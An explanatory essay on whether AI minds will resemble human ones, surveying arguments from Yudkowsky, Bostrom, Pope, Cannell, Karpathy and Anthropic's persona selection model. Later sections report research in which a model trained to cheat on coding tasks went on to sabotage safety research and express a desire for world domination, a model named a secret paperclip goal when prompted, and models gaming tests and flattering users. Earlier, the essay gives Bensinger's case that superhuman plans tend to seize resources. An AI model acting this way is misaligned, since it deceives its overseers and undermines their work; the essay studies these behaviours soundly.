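# The space of possible minds and whether AI will think like humans

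## What does it mean to say that the space of possible minds is vast?

Mind design space is the set of all possible designs for a mind, and human minds occupy a small part of it. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, also includes other animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every form of artificial intelligence that people might create. Some writers on AI argue that because this space is so large, an artificial mind need not resemble a human one. Their critics answer that the minds people actually build may come from a much narrower region.

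Those critics often start from convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages independently arrive at similar solutions. Insects, birds, pterosaurs and bats evolved flight separately, and eyes have evolved many times. If there are only a few good ways to fly or see, there may also be only a few good ways to think, and an AI that thinks well might then think partly as people do. The convergence claim is that different routes to intelligence tend to lead to similar, and partly humanlike, ways of thinking. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) applies the biological term to machines and reports that AI systems and brains converge on similar computational solutions. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) compares the repeated evolution of eyes to AI models that differ in design and training but appear to develop similarly structured internal representations (the patterns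 of activity by which a network encodes a thing or concept).

The usual reply is that the space of possible mind designs is vast. Eyes and wings all evolved by natural selection, on one planet, in bodies that had to feed and breed. According to a short entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this argument, we can safely guess that a human stranger feels anger, can see and speaks a language, because those traits result from pressures on our ancestors, but we have no reason to expect them in a random alien or AI.

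The present argument centres on language models, which developers train in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network processes a very large amount of mostly human text, predicting each next piece from what came before. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to give the actual continuation a higher score. A language model therefore starts out as a predictor of human writing. In post-training, developers train the same network to behave as an assistant and complete tasks, for example by rewarding the responses they want. The argument from the size of mind space is older than these systems and was originally about AI in general.

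### From Sloman's question to Yudkowsky's map

The phrase goes back to 1984, when the British philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Going by the passages that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman cared less about the size of the space than about how it divides up. He expected a "very richly structured space" with "many discontinuities", rather than a smooth scale or a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He proposed surveying what different minds can do, such as recognise a face, solve a problem or appreciate a poem, and then explaining what gives them those abilities. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) lists the contrasts Sloman suggested, including serial versus parallel, fixed versus reprogrammable, and able versus unable to model other minds.

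Such a map would help a good deal in evaluating the convergence claim, because it would show which features of a mind tend to occur together. The later argument about AI relied mainly on the size of the space.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* that "AI" covers every mind outside a small familiar group. He compares it to having a word for "everything that isn't a duck". He calls "What will AIs be like?" a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class like humans, who all share one brain architecture. Any two AI designs, he says, might be less similar to each other than you are to a petunia.

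A biological argument supports the claim that two AIs could be less alike than a person and a petunia. ATP synthase, the rotating molecular machine that makes cells' fuel, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Once many genes depend on another gene, a mutation in that gene tends to disrupt them all, so evolution conserves it. People and petunias therefore share old machinery that two AIs need not share.

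In the comments under *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Phil Goetz agreed that the space of minds is very large but thought the molecular argument invalid, because ATP synthase is a building block, and the same blocks can make very different things. By the same reasoning, he wrote, one could conclude from the presence of the word "the" in every English document that two works of literature from different countries might differ more than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu do. One reader replied that he had missed the point about history, which was that evolution locks parts in place and AI design does not have to. Another asked why two foreign works could not differ that much. The answer was that they could but usually don't, and that "world literature" is a valid category.

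Goetz seems right about the enzyme. Sharing one tells us very little about whether two things think alike, and a petunia does not think at all. The reply about history still supports a weaker claim, that AIs need not have a common ancestor to keep them similar. The last exchange is the most important in the thread, because the difference between "could be" and "usually are" matters again, and more, when Yudkowsky starts to count possible minds.

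Yudkowsky draws the space of possible minds as a sphere. All humans fit in a tiny dot within it, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be far smarter than ours but would still be people in some recognisable sense. A wider volume holds posthuman minds, meaning anything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere is minds-in-general, including AIs too strange to count even as posthuman. The sphere lies within a larger space of optimisation processes, which push the world towards some outcomes over others. These include natural selection, which designs complicated organisms but is not a mind. The drawing has no axes or scale, so the smallness of the dot illustrates Yudkowsky's view but is not evidence for it.

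Yudkowsky also offers an explanation for why people think they know what a generic mind would do. They put themselves in its place, ask what they would do, and get a human answer. Or they imagine the mind doing something, think of the reasons they would refuse, and decide that no such mind could exist. The warning seems sound but fairly narrow. It rules out introspection as a method for predicting AIs, but not predictions that start from how a mind came about. Yudkowsky in fact wants more of that kind of reasoning, and asks people to discuss what a mind's particular makeup would cause. People who make convergence arguments about evolution or training are at least trying to do so.

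Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the human dot its best-known illustration. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" and picks two people who seem to lie at opposite ends of it, the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities look worlds apart because we set our scale by other humans. Lay the two brains side by side, though, and you might not be able to tell whose was whose; a microscope would only strengthen the impression, with the same layered cortex and the same types of neuron. (In a footnote he concedes that differences which look small can matter a great deal to how a brain functions.)

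Bostrom then gives a reason to expect AIs outside the cluster, which the map does not do. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators or its offspring, and a social alien might well resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of this. Its one final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. This argument depends little on the size of the space. Bostrom accepts that evolution pushes minds towards similar motives but denies that building an AI must do so. He adds that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to make than one with humanlike values, a claim that needs evidence from engineering.

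### The counting step

One argument in Yudkowsky's essay does rest on size alone. Among minds whose makeup can be specified in a trillion bits or less, a claim that all minds do X has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does X has as many chances to be true. That number has about 301 billion digits. He therefore urges readers to resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

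Strictly, the figure counts descriptions, and most strings of a trillion bits don't describe a mind. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later version of the argument, counts design choices instead. If making a mind involves at least a billion binary choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 distinct designs. This assumes that every combination yields a working mind, which is doubtful, but even a tiny fraction of that number is enormous.

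Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that the set of possible minds is infinite but countable. If minds are software, each one is a string of binary digits and so corresponds to a whole number, which makes the set countable. It is infinite because a mind whose favourite number is N can always be copied with the favourite number changed to N + 1. Minds could also differ only in their delay after every computational step, with one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the second, and so on without end. The proof works, given its premises, but we can learn little about the variety of minds from their number. Infinitely many minds that differ only in their favourite number would be consistent with convergence.

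The number of possible minds counts against a claim about all minds only if minds have some chance of being exceptions. Suppose that each of K designs independently had a small probability ε of lacking X. The probability that every design has X would be (1 − ε)^K. If K is two to the trillionth power, that is practically zero, even when ε is one in a billion billion. But if something guarantees X in every case, ε is exactly zero and K makes no difference. A reader raised this point in the comment thread with an example from computer science. No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually halt or run for ever, so no mind that is a program of a trillion bits can do so either. The reader's second example, which is true of minds but not of rocks, was that an input always changes a mind's state.

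Someone replied that Yudkowsky had already qualified his claim. He concludes that the space contains a mind with almost any "logically consistent" property you can imagine. With that qualification, the inference holds up reasonably well. It refutes the claim that "all minds must do X" unless X follows from logic or from what it is to be a mind.

The second exception could be large, depending on how "mind" is defined. Yudkowsky complains, fairly, about people who declare that anything which doesn't do it their way is "by definition" not a mind. Yet the argument needs some boundary, and another commenter protested that the essay hardly draws one beyond including human brains and excluding evolution, while AIXI may or may not count. (AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its world and maximises reward.)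 Calling something a mind implies very little if the word covers anything that processes information, but rather more if it covers only things that predict and plan well across many environments. A believer in convergence will want to know how much more. Early in the thread, a reader made a similar complaint, annoyed that Yudkowsky ignored convergence among increasingly general intelligences. That reader expected curiosity and even altruism to be "to some extent convergent", and the count has no bearing on this claim because it is about tendencies.

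### From possible minds to probable ones

To forecast what kind of AI we will build, we also need to know how likely the building process is to produce each possible design. We can't infer this probability distribution from the number of possible designs.

The chance that a mind shares a human trait depends on how its design is selected, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 binary choices determine a trait, and that a mind has the trait in its human form only if all 20 go the human way. If every design is equally likely, the human form appears in one design out of 2^20, or 1,048,576. If instead the building process makes each choice the human way with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the human form appears with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. The set of possible designs is the same in both cases, and the number of other choices that go into a mind doesn't affect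 either probability.

The example doesn't establish convergence either. If the probability for each choice is 0.9 instead of 0.99, the 82% drops to about 12%. If it stays at 0.99 but 1,000 choices must match, the probability is about one in 23,000, so a process with a strong human bias could produce many humanlike traits but almost never a wholly humanlike mind. The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent. If a single cause settles many of them at once, as it would if engineers copied a human brain into software, multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer. Bostrom discusses this case and thinks we may be able to predict such a mind's motives from its human template. In other cases, he thinks we may be able to predict them from the designers' skill and intentions, even if the space of possible goals is strange.

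Minds cannot be drawn evenly from Yampolskiy's infinite space. If every mind on an endless list had the same probability, the probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of one. So "most possible minds" has no definite meaning in that space until someone says how to weight them. Yampolskiy expects future research to bring out the "inhumanity of most possible minds", but he also lists the probability distribution of minds and the attractors in the space among the topics this research has yet to study.

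People sometimes treat the number of possible minds as evidence about which minds will exist. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter argued that nobody should worry yet about simulated minds being tortured, because the human notion of torture applies to only a tiny fraction of possible programs. Another commenter, wedrifid, replied that the size of that fraction has almost nothing to do with the odds, because such a mind would exist only if somebody chose to create it or narrowly failed to build a friendly AI. The same objection applies to the inference that AI will be alien because most possible designs are.

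Arbital does not make that inference. Its version of the argument expressly allows claims about what most mind designs are like. It uses the size of the space to make the fairly hopeful point that if most designs have a property we dislike, a careful designer could perhaps find one that lacks it.

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) attempt the kind of map Sloman wanted. They place cells, animals, robots and AI systems along a few broad dimensions and find clusters with large empty regions between them, which suggests that real minds are spread unevenly across the space. They attribute the gaps to the accidents of evolution, physical constraints and the limits of design. In their map of artificial agents and systems with nervous systems, the artificial agents cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, meaning the capacity to act so as to keep oneself in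 existence. Living things spread much further along the agency axis. So the AI built so far sits well away from us on at least one dimension, though the map is conceptual and doesn't measure the width of the gap.

In the 2012 discussion, a commenter called stcredzero had already asked about the set that matters for prediction, the AIs that a few tens of thousands of researchers are likely to produce in the near term. The commenter noted that this set is finite, though its members might be scattered across a large region. Another reader, Maelin, found it interesting to ask whether the set overlaps much with the minds that evolution could produce, but could not think of a compelling argument on the question.

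## Do the ways we build minds lead back to humanlike ones?

Developers don't pick AI designs at random from the space of possible minds, so we can't infer what AI will be like from the size of that space. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares that inference to a creationist argument that a working protein could never have evolved because nearly all possible proteins do nothing. A protein for seeing green is very unlikely to arise from scratch, but it is about 96% similar to the protein for seeing red, so evolution could produce one by altering the other. AI developers also work from what they already have, mostly human data and earlier AI systems.

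This deals with random sampling, but it doesn't establish where the search ends up. Evolution also went in small steps, and it produced both people and plants. Anyone who expects humanlike AI needs a further reason to think that the steps open to developers lead towards minds like ours.

### Two routes to a clever brain

Crows and parrots use tools and rival apes on some tests of problem-solving, although their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago. In mammals, much of the problem-solving happens in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet. Birds lack this sheet, and their neurons that do comparable work are mostly grouped in clusters. Both structures are part of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, and both contain circuits that pass sensory signals through a similar series of stages.

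In February 2025, *Science* published several studies of how these circuits form. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025) compared developing chicks, mice and geckos. Neurons at corresponding points in the circuits arose at different times and in different brain regions, and gene activity in the excitatory neurons (the ones that stimulate others) diverged early. The researchers take these differences as a sign that birds and mammals evolved their higher sensory circuits separately.

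Zaremba and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp activity, with mammals and reptiles. The excitatory types in the hippocampal regions have also changed little, but those elsewhere in the pallium have diverged. So the circuits converged in how they work, but not in their layout, embryonic origins or many of their cell types.

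The common ancestor of the two lineages already had neurons, a pallium and many of the inhibitory cell types, and its descendants spent the next 320 million years on one planet, looking for food and mates and avoiding predators. There may well be only a few good ways to wire a brain for complex perception, but this case supports a narrower claim, that evolution can reach similar circuits twice from the same parts and under similar pressures. An AI has neither those parts nor those pressures, so any claim that AI will converge on humanlike minds needs a separate argument.

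### Pope's argument from thin surfaces

On a podcast, Eliezer Yudkowsky again pictured the space of possible minds as a sphere, this time with all the humans in one tiny corner. Quintin Pope, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied in March 2023 in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He called the picture extremely misleading, because "real-world data in high dimensions basically never look like spheres".

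The point depends on intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of things varies, however many numbers are used to describe each one. Locating a point on a crumpled sheet of paper in a room takes three numbers, but an ant on the sheet can move in only two directions, so the sheet has an intrinsic dimension of two. It fills almost none of the room. Similarly, a small black-and-white photo might take a million numbers to describe, but almost any million numbers chosen at random would look like static. Pope expects the same of minds, both the powerful intelligences that arise in universes like ours and those that people could build soon. He pictures a sparse hairball of thin, tangled strands with wide gulfs between them.

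If Pope is right, the volume of the sphere is a bad guide to how different two real minds will be. But a thin surface can still extend a long way, just as a one-dimensional line can be any length, so an AI could lie on the same surface as humanity and still be very far from us. Any reason to expect AIs to be close to us must come from the rest of Pope's argument, about learning processes and data.

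Pope says that few learning processes work well. Researchers have tried evolving network designs by simulated evolution, training networks to train other networks, and letting networks edit their own internal numbers, but these methods have mostly worked less well than simpler ones. Like the brain in his account, the methods that worked best combine a great deal of learning to predict with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The brain predicts what its senses will deliver next, while a language model predicts text. Pope adds that the researchers were looking for whatever did well at language, mostly without trying to copy the brain, and arrived at much the same solution as evolution.

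That is less striking because the two searches were only partly independent. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of nerve cells, and reinforcement learning took ideas from the study of animal behaviour. The comparison also relies on a hypothesis about how brains learn. And a list of methods that have failed so far is better evidence about the next few years of AI than about all the learning processes that could work.

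Training data is the other constraint. Developers can train powerful AIs on only a limited number of datasets, and most of that data is human text, much of it from a large scrape of the web called Common Crawl. Pope thinks this makes AIs more like us than similar learning processes alone would. He also thinks differences in data will account for more of the variety among minds than differences in network design or training procedure, because learning processes are much simpler than data. Humans should therefore be spread quite widely through the region of realistic minds, since our lives are diverse and AIs learn from the record of them.

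### The two experiments

Pope cites two findings about neural networks to argue that minds can vary little once the learning process and the data are fixed. Both findings are real, but they support a weaker conclusion than his.

In the first, Moschella and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, stitched together parts of networks that they had trained separately. An encoder turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns that list into an output. Two encoders that start from different random settings produce lists that don't match, so swapping them normally fails. Moschella and colleagues instead described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples, or anchors. If e(x) is the encoder's list for input x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the new description is

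r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ))),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists. Rotating or rescaling all the lists together leaves these values unchanged. A decoder that had learned to read such descriptions from one encoder could then read them from another without further training.

Networks with similar data and tasks can learn nearly the same pattern of similarities among their inputs, even when the raw numbers differ. This suggests that training runs vary little. But this evidence doesn't include a comparison with brains, and two systems could represent the same images as alike and still use them quite differently.

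The second, seemingly more dramatic result comes from *Low Dimensional Trajectory Hypothesis is True* (Li et al., 2021), which trained image classifiers by adjusting only 40 variables. Pope says one of these networks had nearly 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. He infers that the method would yield a set of possible "minds" with an intrinsic dimension of 40 or less.

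The 40 directions came from an earlier training run. Li and colleagues first trained the network with every parameter free to move, saved snapshots as it learned, and extracted the main directions in which the parameters had travelled. Then they trained it again from the same starting point, along those directions alone. The experiment showed that one route through a huge space was simple, but ordinary training had to find that route first. A different random start would give a different set of 40 directions, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the space all the sets cover together. Similarly, a single number, the distance travelled, is enough to describe any one railway journey out of London, but the lines together reach all over the country. Pope grants that ordinary training is much less restricted than training along 40 directions, but he still expects its results to have a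 tiny intrinsic dimension. He may be right, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

### Training on text as distillation

Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. If you have a huge number of examples of a neural network's inputs and outputs, you can train a new network to give the same outputs, even if you can't look inside the original. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, and it works surprisingly well. Cannell argues that human brains are networks too, and that the internet is a vast collection of their partial inputs and outputs. On this view, training a language model on the internet at least partly distils human minds, and the width of mind space is "completely irrelevant".

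He says this view correctly predicted that language models would share our quirks. His examples from 2023 are models that could write poems and code but, like people, had trouble multiplying numbers and were open to flattery and priming (the effect of an earlier cue on a later response).

Distillation is a better reason to expect humanlike AI than anything in the bird case, because it directly links our minds to the model's as cause and effect. But the link is narrower than the term "distillation" suggests. An engineer who distils one network into another can query the first on any input, and often trains the second on the probability the first gave to every possible answer, whereas text records only what people chose to write down. Many different mechanisms could produce the same text, and they wouldn't necessarily behave alike in situations it doesn't cover. Shared weaknesses don't prove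 shared mechanisms either, because a person fails at long multiplication when she can't hold enough digits in mind, while a network may fail for some unrelated reason.

The size of the space therefore still matters, but the relevant space is now the smaller set of mechanisms that fit human writing about equally well. Which of them training produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Much of the argument that followed in 2023 was about this bias.

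### Random plans and different biases

The argument took place under a post by Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve something superhumanly hard, such as inventing software that runs a copy of a human brain at high speed. He thinks carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, since most ways of succeeding at such a task involve seizing resources and removing possible threats. People's plans seldom look like that, he argues, because people have values and styles of thought that overlap heavily. He claims that current machine learning is on course to produce systems that resemble a random plan more than anything a whole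 society of human geniuses would come up with. He thinks training on human text doesn't change this, because a system can model people without resembling them.

Pope objected that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters during training, doesn't pick at random from all the settings that perform well. He also pointed out that human plans come from one search process inside another, learning within evolution, and they don't look random.

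Some commenters thought Pope had misread "random". One said training could still be a random draw with odds that favour some solutions, particularly simple ones. Another reported that gradient descent has roughly the same bias as restarting a network repeatedly until it happens to perform well. He answered that you can describe any training process as a random draw with some set of odds. For the alarming conclusion to follow, Bensinger's side would have to say what the odds are and how they differ from those in human learning.

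In *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous participant dxu asked Pope why it isn't enough that inductive biases differ from ours, and doubted that an arbitrary bias unlike ours would lead to plans like ours. Pope replied that this wasn't at all clear, because people also have different inductive biases and don't all end up with irreconcilable aims. He mentioned split-brain patients, who don't acquire alien values even though surgeons have considerably changed their brains' architecture by cutting the main connection between the two halves. He added that networks that learn from human data also pick up some of our inductive biases.

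Another commenter sided with dxu and proposed a better version of Bensinger's argument. In this version, human plans have special features that come from our biology and culture, and a large neural network will lack many of them, so its plans should differ from ours much more than any two people's plans differ from each other. The commenter put the burden of proof on those who think things will probably be fine, but conceded that the huge quantity of human training data was a "ray of hope".

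This version is clearer than the random plan, and it leaves us to find out how many of those features survive in the text and get into the model. Split-brain patients don't help much here, since both halves of the brain developed in one human body and usually spent years connected. But Pope is right that "different" covers everything from a left-hander to a sand-counting machine. When he considered writing up the full case that brains and artificial networks share inductive biases, he expected to find evidence both ways, with "a small/moderate advantage for the 'convergence' side" and no support for an extreme position. Earlier in the thread he had gone much further, saying that a general intelligence working on principles fundamentally unlike the brain's may not even be possible.

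### The AIXI objection

In the same thread, Cannell made the stronger claim that language models and brains develop very similar internals because they learn from basically the same data, with similar training objectives, by approximating the same ideal method of inference. dxu objected that this "proves too much", because it would apply equally to AIXI, the idealised agent with unlimited computing power.

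AIXI's predicting half considers every program that could have generated its observations and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so shorter programs count more. Hardly anyone would conclude that AIXI thinks as we do, even though it would learn from the physical world like us, aim to predict what comes next, and use the ideal method that brains and networks supposedly approximate.

Cannell answered that such a predictor would recreate human brains, because the programs it evaluates include simulations of whole universes with people in them. dxu pointed out that this is nothing like how people represent one another. A model can also contain simulated humans without those humans choosing its plans.

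The objection succeeds against the argument as Cannell first put it: similar data and objectives do not guarantee similar internals. It is less effective against a version with a limit on computing power. AIXI can afford to simulate universes, whereas a brain or a language model has to economise, and Cannell went on to say that physics allows only a narrow set of efficient solutions. That might be so, but one would have to look inside real systems to find out. dxu asked for exactly that, a check on whether a model's concepts match human ones, and found none of the existing studies satisfactory. (Researchers have since measured more of this similarity, with mixed results.)

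Cannell did not claim that convergence makes AI safe. He noted that all AIXI agents model the world in the same way but might still kill each other if they had different reward functions. Humans also think alike, yet they are not aligned with one another by default. He claims only that distillation can give a model some of our values along with our concepts, because human text also contains plans and value judgements, and that developers can influence which values it absorbs by choosing the data.

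### More reward, less imitation

Pope and Cannell were both writing in the spring of 2023, when language models were trained mostly by prediction, with a little reinforcement learning at the end. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This training rewards solutions that work, even if a person would not have found them the same way.

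*The space of minds*, published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in November 2025, compares the pressures that shape animals with those that shape language models. Animals have to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, and evolution gave them fear, anger and drives for status and reproduction. Social life also demanded a lot of brainpower for tracking friends and enemies. A language model starts as a statistical imitator of human text, which he thinks still provides most of its training signal. Developers increasingly reward it for completing tasks as well, which encourages it to guess what kind of test it is in so as to earn more reward. In what he calls "commercial evolution", they also choose between versions by how users respond, which favours flattery.

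Karpathy, like Yudkowsky, begins by saying that the space of intelligences is large, but he expects AI minds to be strange because of how developers make them. He uses the same reasoning to explain why these systems are so uneven. An animal that fails at any of a wide range of tasks may die, so evolution pushes towards all-round competence, but a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" stays in use. He admits that the picture is muddled because the models are still trained on human writing. The essay gives no figures for how much each pressure contributes.

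More reinforcement learning weakens the premise about data in Pope's argument, but it doesn't make the training recipe less like a brain's, since people learn from reward throughout their lives. Gyges thinks human data will keep most AI fairly close to us, but accepts that some training targets have nothing to do with human values. The example Gyges gives is pure mathematics, one of the subjects on which developers now train their models hardest.

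It is hard to say how much this matters, partly because a training signal's influence depends on more than how much information it contains. If a model writes 10,000 words to solve a problem and learns only whether it passed or failed, it gets at most one bit of information, whereas 10,000 words of human text give it something to learn from at every word. Human writing could still provide far more information even if developers used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. But the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern what the model does when it is trying to succeed at something, which is the behaviour Bensinger was worried about.

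After OpenAI released o1, a model trained in this way to reason at length before answering, dxu wrote that the change "basically obviates" safety arguments that rely on imitation. Mark Xu thought this too strong. He argued that a model that starts with strategies learned from people will often earn its rewards by combining them, and should turn out very different from one that has learned by reward alone. But he said the training may also encourage strategies that no human could follow. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea questioned whether reinforcement learning changes a model's internals much at all, or mostly makes it more reliable at using what pre-training put there. He said post-training had been very bad at changing internals in the past.

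## Is a language model an alien behind a human mask?

The best-known picture in this debate is also about how much post-training changes a model. On 30 December 2022 the Twitter user TetraspaceWest posted a drawing of two shapeless monsters covered in eyes and tentacles. One was labelled "GPT-3", the name of an OpenAI language model. The other, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", had a small smiley face attached. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward depends on people's judgements of the model's answers. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* lists this drawing as the earliest known version of the image. Other users soon redrew it, and Elon Musk shared it in February 2023.

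The monster is a shoggoth, from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. Shoggoths are artificial servants and natural mimics that eventually destroy the aliens who made them. Tetraspace wanted a visual shorthand for something "inhuman and incomprehensible", according to *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*.

The image combines two claims, that the underlying model produced by pre-training is alien and that post-training changes only the surface. Either could be true without the other. If Karpathy is right that models start as imitators of people and later pressures make them stranger, the drawing has the human and alien parts reversed.

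The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi accept the comparison to a monster but not the usual conclusion drawn from it. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) argue that language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, uses prices to explain the resemblance. A firm that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what lithium costs, because the price condenses what thousands of people know. A language model similarly condenses what millions of people have written. Everything in a market or a language model came from people, even though both are too vast for anyone to grasp and neither resembles a person.

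This usefully corrects the idea that whatever lies behind the mask can't have come from us. Farrell goes further and says that none of these systems is intelligent or can make choices on its own behalf. In *AI as social technology*, he and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That view was easier to defend when models mostly answered questions. Developers now train them to pursue tasks over many steps, so we have to ask what drives them, whether or not we call them agents.

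### Is predicting people harder than being one?

Yudkowsky argued for the alien body in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He said that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it, so a model trained on human text could become smarter than the people who wrote it. Many people had assumed this was impossible.

Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves: 8,633, 89, 97. Whoever made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to predict 89, so it must find a factor. It could do this by dividing by each prime in turn, succeeding on the 24th attempt. If each prime had 300 digits, a laptop could still multiply them almost instantly, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover the factors in a reasonable time. Predicting such a list perfectly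 would therefore require an ability that no human has, even though writing it requires only multiplication.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to manage this with large primes. He uses the example to show that the training task has no ceiling at human level. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper is also harder than writing it, since the writers report what happened and a predictor has to foresee it. Predicting human errors is also different from making them. An actress who knows you well enough to guess which mistakes you'll make can play you convincingly without being as error-prone as you. He concludes that the training task is both different from and harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

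In a long reply under the essay, a commenter accepts that the prediction task has no ceiling but argues that this does not imply unhumanlike thinking. Brains also learn to predict, as in Pope's account, and their task has no ceiling either. For example, the commenter had a friend who analysed data from the particle collider that found the Higgs boson, which requires a human brain to model the results of a huge number of collisions. If an unlimited task led to alien thinking, human thinking would be alien too. The commenter argues that what matters is how a system uses its limited resources. People make some mistakes systematically and others at random. The most efficient way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the process that led to it, which pushes the model towards human thinking. A random mistake is hardly worth the effort of predicting. But because models and brains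 have different data, architectures and limits, a model may also find some very unhuman way to predict what a human would say.

Another commenter illustrated the point about difficulty with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in a strong code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. But if a trained system wins only a third of its games, as it would by playing at random, it has not learned to break the code. With the prime list, a limited model would probably learn the format, get the small cases right and guess the rest.

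Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the belief in a human ceiling. He agreed that the AI's task is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if both are done perfectly, and said he had not meant to claim that it was. His rebuttal succeeds, but the claim about humanlike thinking loses most of its support, because a task can be harder than being human while humanlike thinking is still the easiest way to score well on it. One later reviewer added that whether an AI thinks like a human should depend on whether its task is different, not on whether it is harder.

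### The model and its characters

Yudkowsky ends by saying that GPTs are not simulators either, probably alluding to *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. If you pick the next piece of text according to a language model's probabilities, add it and repeat, you get a story or conversation with characters in it. janus compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters to the things those laws govern. The same laws govern rocks and people with quite different values. So asking whether "the model" thinks like a human may be a mistake, because the model could be nothing like a person while some of the characters are a good deal like one. A commenter who quotes this passage sees no conflict with Yudkowsky's view, reasoning that a good enough predictor, sampled repeatedly in this way, is a simulator.

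In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, turn this picture into a theory of AI assistants. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AIs from films and novels, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, when you talk to a chatbot you are mostly talking to a character, and you can predict its behaviour by thinking about its personality.

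Anthropic's *The persona selection model* cites as evidence an experiment in which researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. Claude also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, though the training mentioned neither. On the persona account, the model learns from each example what sort of character would behave that way. Someone who cheats on coding tasks may well be subversive or malicious, so the model starts to behave maliciously in other ways too.

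Some invented numbers show how the inference could work. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being decent and 1% to it being malicious. A malicious character would sabotage code 50% of the time, and a decent one 1% of the time. After one example of sabotage, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. After two, it is about 96%. If the user had asked for sabotaged code, both characters might supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 1%.

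Anthropic found much the same pattern in practice. When its researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the desire for world domination went away. The company compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. Real training is messier than the calculation, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that post-training only updates probabilities of this kind. Still, the effect of the request is good evidence for the theory, because the cheating was the same in both cases and only what it implied about the cheater had changed.

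Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had turned malicious after narrow training. They found an internal feature that they could turn up to strengthen the bad behaviour or down to suppress it. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pre-training data. So the malice seems to have come from what the model learned from human writing.

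Even behaviour that looks like the classic alien AI can come from human writing. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's answer with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged such a goal, but people have written about paperclip-making AIs for years.

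### How much the persona leaves out

Language models also make mistakes that no human character would make. Some have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, while solving much harder problems correctly. Marks and colleagues answer that a story's author may give a character a false belief by accident. If a scientist in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, perhaps the novelist doesn't know the real boiling point. On this view, the model's mistake is a failed portrayal of a competent human.

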